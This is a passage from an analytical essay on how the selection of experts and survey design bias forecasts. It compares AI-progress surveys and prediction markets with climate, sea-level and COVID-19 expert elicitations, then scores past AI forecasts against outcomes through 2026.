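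The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a share of votes is different from a probability. A panellist who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance might expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the vote is then 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 15, or about 31%. Another panellist could reach 31% with a completely different view of AI and of the panel. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so nobody can recover the experts' real probabilities from the published average.

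The institute corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as a predicted share of panellists. Karger defended asking about the vote, because researchers can score the answers and because the panel as a whole may judge better than any one member. He also argued that an error in one question had little effect on the report's main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, and titotal accepted that most of the report was unaffected. But readers wanted to know what the experts themselves believed about AI progress, and the survey could have found out by also asking them directly about probability.

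Bouchard's main complaint was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. A panellist who expected AI to stall had no scenario that fitted. Bouchard also suspected that calling so much progress "slow" would push people's expectations upwards.

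A LEAP author replied that "best matching" covered anything slower than the slow scenario, and that the panellists could understand this. Other questions covered the extremes better, and some panellists had even thought the slow scenario had already happened. This reply answers the complaint about missing options but not the one about influence, since intelligent people can understand a question and still be influenced by its wording. Giving a random half of the panel different scenarios would test for this influence, and the institute has started including wording experiments in LEAP.

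### Metaculus and prediction markets

A Metaculus forecast combines the predictions of the users who chose to answer that question. Bouchard, commenting on titotal's article, describes the site as popular with effective altruists and with users of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AGI soon, but nobody has checked this with a random sample of Metaculus users.

Interest alone could shift a site's median AGI forecast considerably. Suppose 30% of a site's users expect AGI before 2035, and these users are three times as likely as the others to forecast on an AGI question. They would then make up 56% of the forecasters, and the median forecast would fall before 2035 even though most users expect a later date. Weighting forecasters by past accuracy could reduce this effect if accuracy and interest are not closely linked.

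Metaculus's best-known AGI question requires a single system to pass a long adversarial Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write working computer programs and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. At the end of 2024 its median date was about 2031. LEAP's 2050 is almost two decades later, but LEAP requires AI to beat strong professionals in every desk job and then win a vote. A system could pass Metaculus's tests and still fall far short of that standard, although LEAP doesn't require it to assemble a model car. Because the definitions differ, the gap between the dates doesn't measure how much sooner Metaculus users expect AGI than LEAP's experts do. A narrower Metaculus question, on when a reliable, general household robot would exist, had a median of mid-2032 in December 2025.

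Many of the forecasters are now AI agents. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's summer tournament in late August 2026. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that such an agent is usually a leading general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that guides it through its research. If many agents run on the same few models, their forecasts could be far less independent of one another than the same number of human forecasts.

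Prediction markets became a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026, and AI systems also trade on them. Alexander met a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on one market, Kalshi. Traders' influence is proportional to the money they risk, so a few rich or confident people can outweigh many others. Markets favour accuracy over time because people who keep losing have less to bet with, but this works less well for questions about AGI than for questions that resolve quickly and often.

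Extinction is an even harder question for prediction markets, because nobody could collect the winnings from a correct bet on it. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone next year gains nothing by betting, so a market price can't show how many such people there are. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, while hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

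A market on an obscure question may attract very few traders. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a play-money market on one of LEAP's questions, appears to have had 15. They favoured a share of between 5% and 10%, a range that includes the LEAP experts' median of 8%. The market's page showed the experts' answer, so the traders may have copied it.

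## What have climate science and epidemiology learned about choosing experts?

Climate researchers have argued for more than thirty years about which experts to ask, and their results have depended heavily on who counted as an expert. Almost all climate specialists agree that people are warming the planet, but agreement is lower among researchers in neighbouring fields. Economists and natural scientists have also given very different estimates of the damage. Epidemiologists could check many of their COVID-19 forecasts within weeks. Early in the pandemic, experts forecast better than lay people but were still far too confident.

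### Who is an expert on climate damage?

Nordhaus (1994) interviewed 19 people for *Expert opinion on climate change* about the likely economic effects of global warming. Ten were economists, four were other social scientists, and five were natural scientists or engineers. For warming of 3°C by 2090, the median estimate was a loss of 1.9% of world output and the mean was 3.6%, with answers ranging from zero to 21%. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of the mainstream economists.

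With a gap that wide, a panel's estimate depends largely on who is chosen for it. If economists typically say 0.5% and natural scientists 12%, a panel of ten economists and five natural scientists has a mean of about 4.3%. A panel of five economists and ten natural scientists has a mean of about 8.2%. The median changes more, from 0.5% to 12%, because it follows whichever group has the majority.

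Neither discipline was expert on the whole question. Natural scientists know more about what warming does to crops, coasts and rainfall, and economists know more about how well farms and businesses adapt. One participant who had spent a career studying the atmosphere declined to give figures, and marvelled that economists could turn a single global temperature into an estimate of economic harm. The averages therefore left out someone who probably knew the physical side better than most of the panel.

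The economists may also have underestimated the physical risk. Climate scientists have since warned that several parts of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, could pass a tipping point this century, after which a small further change would cause a large shift. Economists' damage estimates typically assume that this won't happen before 2100. Natural scientists may overestimate the damage by overlooking how much a richer society can spend on sea walls and irrigation.

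A policymaker can sometimes act without deciding which discipline is right. In *Climate Change Policy*, Roughgarden and Schneider used a wide range of damage estimates in their analysis, including the outliers. They note that earlier studies that allowed for this kind of uncertainty typically recommended larger emissions cuts.

Later organisers chose economists by their publications instead of using a small panel. Howard and Sylvan (2016) wrote to everyone who had published an article on climate change in a highly ranked economics journal since 1994. In a larger survey from the same series, the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) invited 2,169 economists, and 738 replied (34%). They widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably justify the costs. They sound far more worried than the mainstream economists of 1994, which may partly be because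 there was much more evidence of harm by 2021. But economists who think climate change is a minor problem have less reason to publish on it, so a rule based on climate papers would miss some of the people most like Nordhaus's sceptics.

The economist Robert Pindyck estimated the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the harm done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, by averaging experts' opinions instead of relying on economic models. He surveyed economists and climate scientists who had written highly cited work on climate change, and their answers implied an average cost of more than $200 a tonne. When he removed extreme answers and kept only the experts who were confident in their own estimates, the figure fell to between $80 and $100. Keeping only the confident experts was a second round of selection, and the pandemic forecasts show that confidence is a doubtful reason to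 prefer an expert.

### Who counts as a climate scientist?

The measured level of agreement that people are causing global warming also depends on who counts as an expert. For a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists at universities and government research centres to take part, and about 31% did. One question was whether human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures.

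| Group | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Economic geologists | 47% (48 of 103) |
| US public, in a separate 2008 poll | 58% |
| Meteorologists | 64% (23 of 36) |
| All Earth scientists who replied | 82% |
| Climate scientists who publish mostly on climate change | 97% (75 of 77) |

The much-quoted 97% comes from only 77 specialists, so chance alone could have moved it by several points. Non-response could not have changed it much. Even if specialists who blamed human activity had been three times as likely to reply as other specialists, the true share would still have been about 93%. The same ratio would cut the 82% for all Earth scientists to 60%. Selection can't easily produce a result near 100%, but it has the most effect on results near the middle, and most of the AI results that people argue about are closer to the middle.

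The economic geologists may have answered differently because they study ores and fuels and know less about the atmosphere. Another possible reason is that many work closely with the mining and oil industries, which may attract people who doubt that fossil fuels do much harm, or may encourage that doubt later.

The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2010) explained that scientists often ignore questionnaires, so some researchers have measured agreement indirectly. In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) used public documents to class 903 people as convinced of human-caused warming. These people had contributed to a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, or had signed statements supporting its conclusions. Another 472 were classed as unconvinced because they had signed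 statements disagreeing with those conclusions.

About a third of the 1,372 researchers on the full list were unconvinced. The Journalist's Resource reports that 908 of the researchers on the list had published at least 20 climate papers, and only about a tenth of those 908 were unconvinced. Among the most active publishers, the share was 2% to 3%, which Discover's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* reported as 97–98% agreement. The share fell only because researchers needed more papers to count as experts.

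None of the three percentages estimates opinion in a defined population, because the lists came from people who had chosen to sign something or had worked on an IPCC report. As with the rival petitions on climate and COVID-19, the number of names depends partly on how hard each side looked for them. In a reply to critics on RealClimate, Anderegg and his co-authors pointed out that only three researchers appeared in both groups, two of them because they had signed a statement they did not support. The small overlap shows that the labels separated two distinct camps, but not that either list was a fair sample of its camp.

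Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues again surveyed scientists directly in *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming*. Their question was stricter than Doran and Zimmerman's, which asked whether the human contribution was "significant". A scientist who attributes only a quarter of the warming to people could say yes to that. Agreement again rose with expertise, and among respondents with more than ten peer-reviewed climate papers, 90% explicitly agreed that greenhouse gases from human activity were the dominant cause of recent warming.

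PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency that ran the survey, invited about 6,550 people in 2012, and 1,868 (29%) answered the first question (PBL, 2015). It deliberately invited about 200 people who had signed statements critical of mainstream climate science, to make sure the main criticisms were represented. For several questions, it showed these people's answers separately so readers could see how much they affected the total.

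This design also makes it possible to estimate how opinion affected willingness to reply. The critics were about 3% of the people invited but almost 5% of the respondents, so roughly 45% of them must have replied, 1.6 times the rate of about 28% among everyone else. Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in ESPAI, but many known dissenters did respond to this climate survey, so sceptics don't always stay away. People who have signed a public statement are probably unusually willing to speak up, though, and quieter doubters may have behaved differently.

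### Do publication counts measure expertise?

A researcher's paper count may reflect how long they have stayed in the field as well as how well they understand it. Suppose 80% of new climate researchers accept the mainstream view. Each year, 5% of those who accept it and 10% of those who doubt it leave the field, perhaps because doubters find it harder to get grants or enjoy the work. After twenty years, 92% of those who remain accept the mainstream view, though nobody has changed their mind. Long-serving researchers have the most papers, so agreement would rise with publication count even if nobody had learned anything from the research.

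Reviewers could add to this effect by rejecting papers that challenge the majority, but they don't reject every critic. About half of the critics who answered the PBL survey had published on climate change only outside peer-reviewed journals, so the other half had passed peer review at least once.

Choosing experts by citations can miss important researchers. Charles David Keeling began the continuous measurements that proved carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere, yet *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* found that citations of his work did not increase much until about 1995. A citation rule applied in 1980 could easily have excluded him. The *Addendum* to a study of climate scientists' media visibility describes a sample of the 386 researchers with the most citations for work on climate change, and acknowledges that someone very accomplished in a neighbouring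 field such as meteorology would not qualify. AI surveys that use author lists can also miss specialists in computer security or economics, who may know a good deal about how AI could cause harm.

In climate science, physical evidence can settle whether the high agreement among experts reflects knowledge. Physicists have measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, satellites have recorded the change in the heat leaving the Earth, and temperatures have risen broadly as earlier models projected. A reader who distrusts every survey of climate scientists can still examine these results, because the case for human-caused warming has never depended on surveys.

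Media coverage adds another selection effect. Verheggen and colleagues found that respondents who considered human influence on the climate insignificant reported the most frequent media coverage. Journalists looking for balance may seek out the few dissenters, so people who follow the debate on television could think scientists are far more divided than they are.

Another way to define experts is by the job they have done. In 2024 the Guardian wrote to 843 lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports published since 2018, and 380 replied (45%). Nearly 80% expected the world to warm by at least 2.5°C this century, and only 6% thought it would stay within the international target of 1.5°C. If the whole group had been evenly split, pessimists would have had to be about four times as likely to reply as the rest to produce an 80% majority, so most IPCC authors probably were pessimistic. Their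 forecast could still be wrong, because warming by 2100 depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people emit, and an expert on clouds or glaciers has no special knowledge of what governments will do.

### A broad survey and a small panel

Two teams forecast sea-level rise with very different groups of experts. For *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300* (2020), Horton, Khan and colleagues wrote to every scientist they could reach who had published at least six papers on sea level in the previous five years. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought specialists together at two workshops, one in the US and one in the UK.

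| | Horton and colleagues | Bamber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Authors of at least six recent papers on sea level | Active ice-sheet researchers, chosen by the organisers |
| Invited | 817 | 31 |
| Took part | 106 (13%) | 22 (71%) |
| Method | Online survey | Two-day workshops |
| 66% range for 2100, high emissions | 0.63 to 1.32 m | 0.8 to 1.7 m |
| 90% range for 2100, high emissions | 0.45 to 1.65 m | 0.6 to 2.4 m |

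The survey and the panel differ most at the upper end, which matters most to someone building a sea wall. A city that protected itself against all but the worst 5% of outcomes would need to prepare for 1.65 metres of sea-level rise according to the survey and 2.4 metres according to the panel.

Horton and colleagues suggest that ice-sheet specialists may expect a greater sea-level rise than the wider field. Only 13% of their own respondents named ice sheets as their expertise. However, the researchers found no relationship between respondents' projections and their discipline, career stage or location. If specialism explained the gap, the ice-sheet experts in the survey should have given higher projections than the other respondents. There were only about 14 of them, so the survey could have missed a real difference.

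The procedure could also explain the gap. At the workshops, experts estimated snowfall, melting and ice loss separately for each of three ice sheets. They also judged whether an extreme result in one would make an extreme result in another more likely, and allowing for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Someone filling in an online form has less reason to think about several things going wrong at once. An organiser would have to use both procedures with randomly chosen members of the same group to find out how much the choice of people mattered.

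Bamber and colleagues also weighted experts by how well each had assessed their own uncertainty on 16 test questions with known answers. According to their supplementary material, only eight people received any weight, and two of those had 58% of it. Still, the median changed little when the answers were combined in other ways. Before the team added the melting already under way, the eight experts' weighted median for the ice sheets' contribution was 43 cm. With equal weights it would have been 46 cm. The American and European workshops, analysed separately with slightly different weighting rules, gave medians of 44 and 42 cm.

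The two similar panels could still share a bias, because the same organisers chose both. The organisers looked for people with recent publications and a role in major ice-sheet projects, and tried to balance age, gender and specialism. A 71% participation rate means that most of the chosen experts took part, but that doesn't help if the organisers overlooked a school of thought.

In the broad survey, the most common reason people gave for declining was that they felt they didn't know enough about projecting sea level. Their absence may have improved the average if they had little to contribute. But some of them may have been experts who understood how uncertain the subject was, in which case the people who stayed would have given ranges that were too narrow.

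The two studies were not fully independent either. Horton's respondents named a 2016 paper by Rob DeConto and David Pollard more often than any other source as an influence on their forecasts for 2100. The paper modelled how tall ice cliffs in Antarctica might collapse, and DeConto was also a member of the American workshop. A mistake in that model could therefore have affected both results.

In its next major report, the IPCC included a low-probability scenario with poorly understood ice processes. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the scenario's 83rd percentile as 1.61 metres, close to the 1.7 metres from Bamber's panel. The match is weak confirmation, because the IPCC had used the panel's estimates as one of its inputs.

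### Forecasting the pandemic

Forecasts of sea level in 2100 are as hard to check today as forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but forecasts about COVID-19 could soon be checked. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults in April 2020 to make four predictions about the rest of the year. For each prediction, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

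| | Experts | Lay people with high numeracy | All lay people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 (median forecast) | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 (median forecast) | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | About 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide (median forecast) | 10 | 30 | 50 | About 4.6 |
| Ranges that contained the truth, out of four (mean) | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3 if well calibrated |

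The experts did better on every question, but they badly underestimated the number of deaths. Their ranges were also too narrow. Their 75% ranges should have contained the true answer three times in four, but did so less than half the time. They were most accurate on death rates, perhaps because they knew that other scientists had already published estimates.

Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, so they had no invitation list and no response rate. They counted as an expert anyone who worked as an epidemiologist, statistician, mathematical modeller, virologist or clinician. The sample included 65 statisticians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. The researchers argue that a stricter choice of experts would, if anything, have increased the experts' advantage over the public. That is plausible, but the experts had chosen to answer an unpaid survey about COVID-19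 at the height of the first wave, whereas most lay participants came from standing survey panels, so some of the experts' advantage could come from following the news more closely than a typical statistician or doctor did.

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, defined experts more narrowly, as researchers who had spent a substantial part of their careers building or interpreting models of infectious disease. They approached 72 by email and through a Slack channel for modellers, and 41 took part in at least one of 13 weekly surveys between February and May 2020. About 19 answered in a typical week.

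Even these specialists forecast badly at first. In the first four surveys, their combined forecast of US cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the first five surveys, the median expert did worse than an imaginary "unskilled forecaster" who treated every number between the panel's lowest and highest predictions as equally likely. From the fifth survey onwards, the combined forecast was only 2.5% too high on average. McAndrew and Reich had started giving the panel weekly feedback on 9 March, which probably helped. But case numbers were also growing more slowly by April, which made the next week's total easier to predict.

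The panel's combined forecasts were much better calibrated than the British experts were as individuals. McAndrew and Reich averaged everyone's probabilities with equal weight, and the combined 90% range contained the true number of cases in all 13 weeks. Averaging helps because it preserves disagreement. If one modeller expects 10,000 to 20,000 cases and another expects 50,000 to 100,000, the combined forecast covers both ranges. A group can therefore be well calibrated even if most of its members are overconfident.

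One of the March surveys shows how much a few unusual members can matter. Recchia and colleagues report that 18 modellers estimated the smallest, most likely and largest number of US cases by 29 March. The actual number, about 139,000, was above the largest estimate of all but three modellers. A smaller panel, or one chosen from a single research group, could easily have included none of those three.

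Giving more weight to the modellers with the best records did not clearly improve the forecasts, because the same people were not consistently the best. An average that weighted all modellers equally was more dependable. It ranked in the better half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, though it was rarely the most accurate.

Other evidence also suggests that a stricter definition of expert doesn't guarantee better forecasts. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two studies, one in Germany and Poland and one in the United Kingdom, that compared people with mathematical models. The people tended to predict COVID-19 cases better than the models and deaths worse, even when the researchers counted only the self-declared experts. But in early May 2020, McAndrew and Reich's panel of modellers predicted US deaths by the end of the year more accurately than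 forecasters on Metaculus did. The panel's median was 256,000 and the Metaculus forecast was 197,000, while the eventual figure was at least 336,000. Recchia and colleagues mention other COVID-19 questions on which Metaculus users beat the experts.

Prominence may be a particularly bad criterion for choosing experts. Recchia and colleagues cite research by Philip Tetlock and others which found that experts who appeared in the media more often were more overconfident about geopolitics. This may be because journalists prefer people who sound certain, or because such people seek out journalists. An organiser who picks famous experts, or who keeps only the confident answers as Pindyck did in one of his calculations, may therefore end up with experts who are worse at judging what they don't know.

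### What carries over to AI?

Doran and Zimmerman's famous climate result is a poor model for surveys on AI risk. They asked about the cause of something that had already happened, and their respondents shared well-tested physical models. AI researchers have no agreed model for estimating the date of HLMI from computing power, let alone the probability of extinction. When agreement about warming rises with expertise, a reader can check the physics to see whether the experts have learned something. No comparable body of measurements exists for checking risk estimates that rise with the time people have spent thinking about AI safety. Nordhaus's survey is a closer match, since it also asked for a single number that depended on technical facts, human adaptation and unprecedented events.

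The pandemic forecasters had a different advantage, which was quick feedback. They could learn from a mistake within a week, and after 13 weeks their organisers had a record of who had done well. Forecasters can get similar feedback on AI's benchmark scores or the length of software tasks it can complete, but not on extinction, and feedback on HLMI may take years. The pandemic is still a warning about AI timelines, because it showed that experts in a fast-moving subject can underestimate its speed. Modellers who understood exponential growth better than almost anyone made forecasts that were far too low when cases were growing fastest.

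Some of the methods don't depend on physics or quick feedback. Bamber and colleagues gave their experts fixed temperature paths, so that their opinions about future warming didn't affect their ice forecasts. An AI survey could specify what AI systems can do in a given year and then ask safety researchers how likely those systems are to escape human control. Other people could estimate when such systems will arrive. The XPT did part of this with a follow-up question that assumed AGI by 2070.

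AI Impacts could also copy the Dutch climate survey and invite known critics as a separate, labelled group. It could list researchers who have publicly dismissed extinction risk and others who have signed warnings about it, and record how many in each group replied. If the response rates were very different, their ratio would be the first direct measurement of how a publicly stated opinion affects participation in ESPAI, though it would probably exaggerate the effect among researchers who have never taken a public position.

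## Does scoring past forecasts show which groups were biased?

Most of the groups whose AI forecasts can now be scored expected slower progress than happened. On most scored questions, AI specialists' forecasts were too late, though closer to the truth than superforecasters' forecasts. Groundless optimism should have made the specialists' forecasts too early. But they may have come closer than superforecasters without knowing more, because when every group underestimates progress, the most optimistic group comes closest, whatever the reason for its optimism.

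### Separating optimism from knowledge

AI Impacts argues that optimists are more likely to go into AI research. If that were the only reason a group predicted early dates, events should on average happen later than the group predicted. If the group predicted early dates because it knew more, its forecasts should be more accurate than other people's.

A group can be biased and still make the most accurate forecast. If well-informed people picked at random would expect a milestone in 20 years, and a group selected for optimism expects it in 12, the group has an eight-year bias. But if the milestone arrives after 6 years, the group's forecast is off by 6 years, and correcting for the bias would have increased the error to 14.

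Questions on which progress was slow are therefore as important as those on which it was fast. People who are merely optimistic expect fast progress on every question, so they do well when progress is fast and badly when it is slow. People with real knowledge should do better than others on both kinds of question.

### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that superforecasters and experts in each field gave to the actual outcomes. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI reached that standard in July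 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. All four results depended on how quickly AI models improved after 2022, so someone who was right about that would have done well on all four. Treated as one surprise, the results favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would raise that to about 65 to 1, but this would be valid only if the results were independent.

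Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

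Experts were therefore more hopeful than superforecasters about technology in both fields, but this improved their scores only in AI. Selection for optimism would produce this pattern. However, the climate experts and AI experts were mostly different people, and there were only two climate questions.

The two groups' overall scores were about equal, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the existing trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who usually expected little change would therefore have scored well on much of the tournament and badly on AI.

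A bet about the same olympiad shows how little one question should change our trust in a forecaster. In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He had made it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Christiano gave it about 8%. Christiano reasoned that if they had deserved equal trust before, Yudkowsky's forecasts would deserve twice the weight of Christiano's after a gold medal (16 ÷ 8). Without one, Christiano's would deserve 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's (92 ÷ 84).

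AI won gold, so Yudkowsky gained the larger amount. But Christiano had also written that it would be reasonable not to change the weights much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

### Forecasters who expected AGI soon

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its followers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, about twice the share among AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. If these forecasters expected HLMI soon only because they tended to overestimate AI progress, they should have overestimated it for 2025 too.

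| Measure at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
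| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters overestimated one benchmark out of five and underestimated revenue by almost half. Their clearest overestimate was of public concern, perhaps because people absorbed in a subject expect others to become interested too. Some had the advantage of answering after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record to 24%. Even so, these results are hard to explain if their early dates came only from optimism about AI.

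Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did very slightly better, by an amount that could be due to chance. So the results don't show that the people with the earliest dates understood AI best, either.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd had joined LEAP in August 2025, and much of his evidence comes from its questions.

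| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above every group's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
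| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest's followers gave a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, which was almost exactly right. More than half a year later, Todd forecast only 32% by the end of 2026, and most other forecasters were lower still. On this benchmark, the self-selected enthusiasts did much better than the carefully recruited panel.

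The Forecasting Research Institute collected the task-length forecasts in spring 2026. They hardly differ between groups, and superforecasters were slightly ahead of experts, so Todd's ranking of the groups doesn't hold on every question.

Todd's timing also makes underestimates easier to find. Benchmark records can only rise, so a forecast for December can prove too low in July, but it can't prove too high until the year ends. If ten forecasts for December were too low and ten too high, a writer in October might find six that AI had already beaten and none known to be too high. This can't explain most of the misses in the table, because scores of 94% against 32% and 53% against 23% are too far apart. Timing matters more for close results such as the revenue forecast.

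Company leaders look worse in another record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known public predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025 had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code. The fourth miss was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

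All four misses were too early, as one would expect from people who are optimistic about AI or profit from excitement about it. But the ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most of what these people say. Its results are also compatible with Todd's finding that what leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months, because a prediction for 2025 that comes true in 2026 counts as a miss in the ledger.

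*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters known for early dates, was also slightly too fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so something the scenario placed a year ahead would take 13 to 17 months. The three reached this verdict even though two of them had helped write the scenario. But the same forecast can look too early or too late depending on the measure and the month. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up its own development by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later.

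Selection can also distort the outcomes that forecasts are scored against. In an experiment, METR found that AI sped up programmers by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. Lifland and colleagues explain that METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff estimated a factor of about four in an internal survey, and Lifland and colleagues think they probably exaggerated. Someone who had forecast a doubling of speed would look too optimistic judged by the experiment and too pessimistic judged by the survey.

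### The mathematics forecast

The largest miss so far is the forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054. Less than two years later, in September 2026, AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Formal validation could take several more years, but the forecast would still be more than two decades too late.

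Announcements about other famous problems soon followed. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists AI-generated work from one month on four of the Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

In May, before the September result, AI had already solved a major problem by disproving the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

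Lists of solved problems give an incomplete picture because people are more likely to write a paper when AI succeeds. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, of which only 103 were still open. A list drawn up in advance is a better guide to AI's success rate. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI had solved ten of the 49 open problems in a collection by Epoch AI, five alone and five with human help. One solution was a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23, which mathematicians had long sought. Even with a success rate of only one in five, AI solved these problems far earlier than the 2024 forecast, which put the first such solution three decades away.

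Non-response is unlikely to explain the error, and the researchers who didn't reply had probably underestimated AI too. If only one respondent in ten expected a solution by 2026, the median for everyone invited could have been 2026 only if people with that view replied at a ninth of the rate of everyone else.

A carefully recruited panel of experts did not foresee it either. In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 60% by 2040. This was much earlier than the ESPAI date, partly because LEAP counted help, but AI did it only about a year after the survey. Todd, who had argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, gave AI a 7% chance of doing it by December 2027.

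Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. But when enough public figures make predictions, someone will be right about almost anything, so one correct forecast picked out afterwards is weak evidence about company leaders as a group.

One early solution can't show that a person whose median date was 2054 was badly calibrated, because that person might still have given 2026 a 5% chance, and events with a 5% chance do happen. The case that researchers' forecasts were too late is stronger because the benchmark and olympiad results also came earlier than they predicted, although most of these results stem from the same progress in AI reasoning.

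### Would later dates have been better?

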